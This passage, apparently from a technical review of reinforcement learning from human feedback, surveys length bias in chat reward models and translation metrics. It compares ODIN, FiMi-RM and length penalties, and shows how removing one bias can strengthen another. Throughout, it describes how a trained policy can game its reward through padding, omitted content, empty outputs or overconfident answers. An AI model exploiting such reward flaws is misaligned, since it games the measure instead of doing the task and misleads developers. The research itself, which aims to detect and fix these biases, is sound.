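On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. The last column shows results for a reward that ignored content and was highest when an answer reached a target length. This reward worked about as well as the learned reward models.

The judges may also favour long answers, but that does not fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

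The preference data favoured long answers only slightly, but the reward models exaggerated this. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to the way reward models learn. On most comparisons, the model did not clearly favour either answer at any point in training. When it did strongly favour one, it was usually the longer answer, whether or not that matched the preference label.

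The simple fixes had mixed results. A length penalty stopped PPO from raising the reward at all on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but judges preferred these answers to ordinary PPO's only 44% of the time. Another fix removed training pairs until the longer answer was preferred in half of those left. This clearly worked on Stack, where the answers were shorter than the starting model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

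### ODIN: one head for quality and one for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the architecture of the reward model. An ordinary reward model has a single head, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has two heads, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and training minimises the sum of three kinds of loss:

ranking loss: −log σ( r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺) − r_Q(y⁻) − r_L(y⁻) )

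length loss, for each answer: |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

orthogonality loss: |W_Q · W_L|

Here y⁺ is the answer raters preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. The ranking loss trains the two heads together to predict the raters' choice, so the length head can account for the part of that choice explained by length. The length loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. The orthogonality loss keeps the heads' weight vectors, W_Q and W_L, at right angles, so that they use different parts of the representation. Setting the weights to zero would also minimise this loss, so Chen and colleagues fix the norm of both vectors. Before reinforcement learning, they discard the length head and use r_Q as the reward.

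ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons of chat answers. Its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with answer length, and its accuracy on new comparisons was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

ODIN removed less of the length bias than the near-zero correlation suggests. When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. When they preferred the longer one, it agreed 82.4% of the time, down from 86.8%. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN chose it in about 73% and the ordinary model in about 78%. The length loss uses batches that mix answers to many prompts, so the correlation can reach zero while the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in reinforcement learning.

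### Comparing policies at equal length

Judges may share the reward model's taste for long answers, so a higher win rate can simply reflect longer output. Chen and colleagues therefore compared policies with similar average lengths. GPT-4 judged each policy against the starting model, Vicuna-7B, on 300 prompts, and the win score was

50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts

A policy with 150 wins, 60 ties and 90 losses would score 70. For each method, the researchers plotted the win scores of many training runs against average length and drew a line, called the Pareto front, through the best results. A method is better if its front is higher at the same length.

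They trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the policy's most likely one. The table shows how much tuning each method received.

| Method | Settings tried |
|---|---|
| PPO with the ordinary reward model | Up to 324 combinations of learning rate, KL weight, update size, batch size and reward clipping |
| ReMax with the ordinary reward model | Two learning rates and more than a dozen KL weights, with and without reward clipping |
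| Length penalty, r − α · length | Four values of α with PPO and six with ReMax |
| ODIN | Both extra losses given a weight of 1, and a smaller search over the reinforcement learning settings |

With both algorithms, ODIN's front was higher than the baselines' at every length from 210 tokens up. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The baselines' fronts included the runs with reward clipping and length penalties. In a separate comparison with matched training settings, the length penalty did better than the ordinary reward but worse than ODIN.

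Eight college students then compared the best ODIN policies with the best length-penalty policies at three similar lengths, on 60 prompts each. They preferred ODIN at all three lengths, and the margin was wider for longer answers. General knowledge and reasoning scores stayed within about two points of the starting model's for every policy tested. The largest gains were on a test of truthfulness.

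The extra tuning should have helped the baselines, because a Pareto front keeps only the best runs and a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky one. ODIN still did better, which makes the result more convincing.

The length penalty may still have been too weak. Chen and colleagues tried no α above 0.001, which subtracts only 0.1 points for every 100 extra tokens. They clipped rewards at 2 or 4 points, which suggests that ordinary rewards varied by much more than 0.1. A larger α might have narrowed the gap.

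A fixed α also has a more basic weakness. The value that removes the correlation between reward and length is

α = Cov(r, length) / Var(length)

Both quantities change as the policy's answers change, so an α that is right at the start of training may be wrong later. ODIN learns its correction from the preference data and doesn't use α during reinforcement learning, but the correction could also become outdated as the policy moves away from those data.

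### A smaller advantage in a later test

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, repeated the comparison with newer models and added a new method, FiMi-RM. It alternates between training a small network to predict the reward from length alone and training the reward model to rank answers correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Unlike a fixed penalty, the small network can fit a curve. The fitted curve showed the reward rising almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattening, so a constant-slope penalty that suits short answers would overcorrect long ones.

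The table shows win rates against the starting model, judged by GPT-4 and statistically corrected for length. In best-of-8, each reward model chose one of eight answers. For DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, each reward model relabelled about 8,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
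| Ordinary | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

ODIN outperformed the penalty in all four columns, but by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and differences that small could be due to chance. FiMi-RM outperformed the penalty by 1.7 to 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues used one fixed coefficient for the penalty, apparently without searching for the best one, so their test was less favourable to the penalty than Chen and colleagues' test. They also left out PPO because it needs a lot of computation and is sensitive to settings. Their results therefore support the ranking of the methods but give little evidence of how well each would keep working during long reinforcement learning.

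*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compares several redesigned reward models, not including ODIN, with a PPO penalty of 0.001 per unit of length. Its own reward model had the lowest correlation with length of those tested, but it was still 0.468.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A policy that can no longer gain reward by writing more may gain it in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table shows averages over the four copies they trained at each value of λ.

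| λ | Length in tokens | Correct answers to quiz questions | Average confidence the model stated | Correct answers to multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 52% | 82% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 84% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with λ = 8 the model answered far fewer quiz questions correctly and was more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success. The four copies varied a lot, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for quiz accuracy, and the drop in accuracy at λ = 4 could be due to chance.

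Lamparth and colleagues explain the change by the fact that hedging takes words and reward models tend to prefer confident answers. Their theory gives the size of such effects in a simple case. Suppose that length, confidence and quality follow bell curves in the starting policy's answers, and that the reward is the sum of all three. If developers remove length from the reward and the KL penalty has weight β, then on average

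confidence changes by −Cov(length, confidence) / β

quality changes by −Cov(length, quality) / β

The covariances are calculated over the starting policy's answers. If its longer answers hedge more, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its longer answers are also better, quality falls. Both effects depend on the policy, so one cannot predict them by testing the reward model on other systems' answers.

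The formulas apply to both penalties and redesigned reward models, since they assume only that length no longer affects the reward. ODIN could therefore have the same side effect, but Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward model biases and found that none reported enough to show it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

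They also retested a published method that estimates the effect of length on a reward model's scores and subtracts it. When all answers were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the new correlation was stronger than the original. This can't be seen in the pooled figure, just as ODIN's remaining preference for the longer of two answers can't be seen in its correlation of −0.03.

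### Translation metrics often favour shorter output

Learned translation metrics tend to have the opposite bias. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this bias in two ways, using professionally corrected translations in ten language pairs.

In the first test, they took the opening five segments of each document, usually one or two sentences each, and joined them into passages of one to five segments. They treated the translations as error-free, so a longer passage should have scored as well as a shorter one.

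The second test compared translations of the same source text. A language model wrote several versions of each translation, and the researchers kept pairs that differed in length but two professional annotators judged equally good. This left 1,759 pairs, covering translation in both directions between English and the ten languages. A metric without a length bias would prefer the shorter version half the time.

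| Metric | Drop in score from one segment to five, out of 100 | Shorter version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 54.2% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 | 55.3% |
| xCOMET-XL | not tested | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 2.5 to 9.3 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 5.4 to 13.5 | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 as a judge (Pro in the first test, Flash in the second) | 1.8 to 8.6 | 41.5% |

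Every metric in the first test gave longer passages lower scores in all ten languages. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so one or two flaws that the professionals overlooked could produce a drop like MetricX's. But the steepest drops would require several such flaws in a few sentences. Giving MetricX a reference reduced its drop but didn't eliminate it.

The second test is closer to training, where a reward model compares translations of the same source. With 1,759 pairs, chance would rarely move the result more than about 2.3 percentage points from 50%, so all three learned metrics show a real but small preference for shorter translations. The figure for MetricX may be too low, because the researchers had used its reference-based version to discard pairs with very different scores.

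The average also combines very different results across languages. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 75.7% of Japanese–English pairs but in only 41.8% of English–German pairs. Gemini favoured longer translations, as chat reward models do.

### Training MetricX to predict errors per token

Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX's problem with long passages to its training data. MQM adds up errors, so long texts usually have worse totals, and long translations with no errors are rare. The metric had apparently learned to predict errors from length alone. Larger versions of MetricX, trained on the same data, rated shorter translations better at least as often as smaller versions did.

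To test this explanation, they retrained the metric to predict error density, the MQM error score e divided by the segment's length l, and converted the prediction back afterwards:

training target: d = e / l

final error score: e = d · l

The retrained metric's scores fell less as passages grew, and most of the improvement was in passages longer than three segments. Its agreement with human raters was slightly better on single sentences and up to 1.5 points worse on the longest texts. Changing the metric itself in this way reduces length bias with little apparent drawback, but the researchers intended it as a diagnosis. They did not test it on the pairs of equally good translations or train a policy against it.

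Developers who tried it as a reward would need to keep the second step, because a policy rewarded on density itself could improve its score by padding. A 20-token translation with 2 points of errors has a density of 0.1, and adding 20 unnecessary tokens that contain no errors would halve that to 0.05.

### Why a length penalty for chat would harm translation

A penalty that offsets a chat model's bias toward long answers would strengthen a translation metric's bias toward short translations. Suppose MetricX scores two equally good translations −2.0 and −2.3, and the second is 6 tokens longer. Lamparth and colleagues' milder penalty, 0.04 points per token, would widen the gap from 0.30 to 0.54. Leaving out a 10-token clause would also reduce the penalty by 0.4 points, and the metric might deduct less than that for the omission.

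The same coefficient would be far too large for CometKiwi, which has a much narrower scale. A 20-token translation would incur a penalty of 0.8, but in the German–English test described earlier, CometKiwi's average scores for a commercial system's translations and for empty outputs differed by only 0.257. The policy would therefore get a higher reward for empty outputs.

Retuning the coefficient would solve the problem of scale but not of direction. For a metric that overrates short translations, the formula for α gives a negative value, which turns the penalty into a bonus for every extra token and encourages padding. CometKiwi would need a bonus for Japanese–English and a penalty for English–German. The right length also depends on the source sentence, which a penalty on total tokens doesn't take into account.

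The length-ratio rule from He et al. avoids most of these problems because it accounts for the source's length and leaves the scores of accepted translations unchanged. It neither corrects nor strengthens a metric's length bias within the accepted range.

A small preference for short translations is also a poor guide to which exploits a policy will learn. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on MetricX with a language check and blamed its poor translations on added content, although MetricX slightly favours shorter text when scoring ordinary translations. Developers therefore need to look for both omissions and additions in the policy's own output.

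### What a direct comparison in translation would need

The chat results favour redesigning the reward model over adding a penalty, but the margin varies between experiments. They also concern a bias that most translation metrics do not share. The translation experiments in earlier sections mostly test one kind of remedy at a time. Yan and colleagues came closer to comparing the two kinds by pairing BLEURT with either an outside check or a second learned metric, but they did not rebuild BLEURT in either case.

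A direct test could start four training runs from the same policy, and each run should receive the same amount of tuning. The runs would use an original metric, the original metric with a rule, a repaired metric, and the repaired metric with the rule. For length, the repaired metric could be the density-trained MetricX, and the rule He and colleagues' length limits. The fourth run matters most in practice because it would show whether developers who have repaired a metric still need the rule.
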